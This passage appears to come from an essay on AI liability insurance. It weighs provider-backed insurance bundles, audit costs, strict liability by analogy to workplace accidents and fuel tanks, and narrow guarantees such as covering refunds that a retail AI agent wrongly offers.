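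A $20,000 audit that prevents a fifth of a retailer's losses pays for itself only if the retailer's expected losses exceed $100,000 a year. The retailer in the pricing example expected $28,000. But a provider that covered 10,000 such retailers would expect losses of $280 million a year, so a change to its model that prevented just 1% of them would save $2.8 million. Bundles therefore seem more likely to reduce harm by giving the provider a reason to improve its model than by having it inspect small customers. Cheap checks can also work for moderate losses, as they did for fuel tanks, where an insurer needed to know little more than a tank's age and construction.

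A provider has technical knowledge that most insurers lack, but it also profits from selling the product it insures. Members of the nuclear mutual can pressure a careless plant owner, but nobody has that power over an AI provider when the provider alone backs the bundle. An outside insurer helps only if it bears a substantial share of the losses and understands AI well enough to object.

Clear liability makes it harder for insurers to save money by disputing blame. Trout's best example is workplace accidents. In the 1910s, US laws made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, and insurers sent engineers to make factories safer. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though technology was also changing. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that a similar strict liability rule for AI could make insurance so expensive that the rule hurts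 the people it is meant to protect.

A bundle can partly solve this problem without a new law. The provider could promise to pay for every refund its agent offers outside the retailer's written policy, whoever made the mistake. Even Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can price narrow guarantees of an AI system's performance, though they doubt this would work for broader safety risks, where failure is harder to define.

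Federal law gave tank owners another reason to cooperate with insurers by requiring them to have coverage. An owner who disliked a private insurer's demands had to find another insurer or close the tank. CSIS argues that many US businesses effectively can't do what they can't insure, which would give AI insurers similar power without a mandate. So far this power looks limited, because businesses have kept adopting AI while insurers have been excluding it from coverage. A retailer that finds a bundle's conditions too strict can still run its agent without a bundle.
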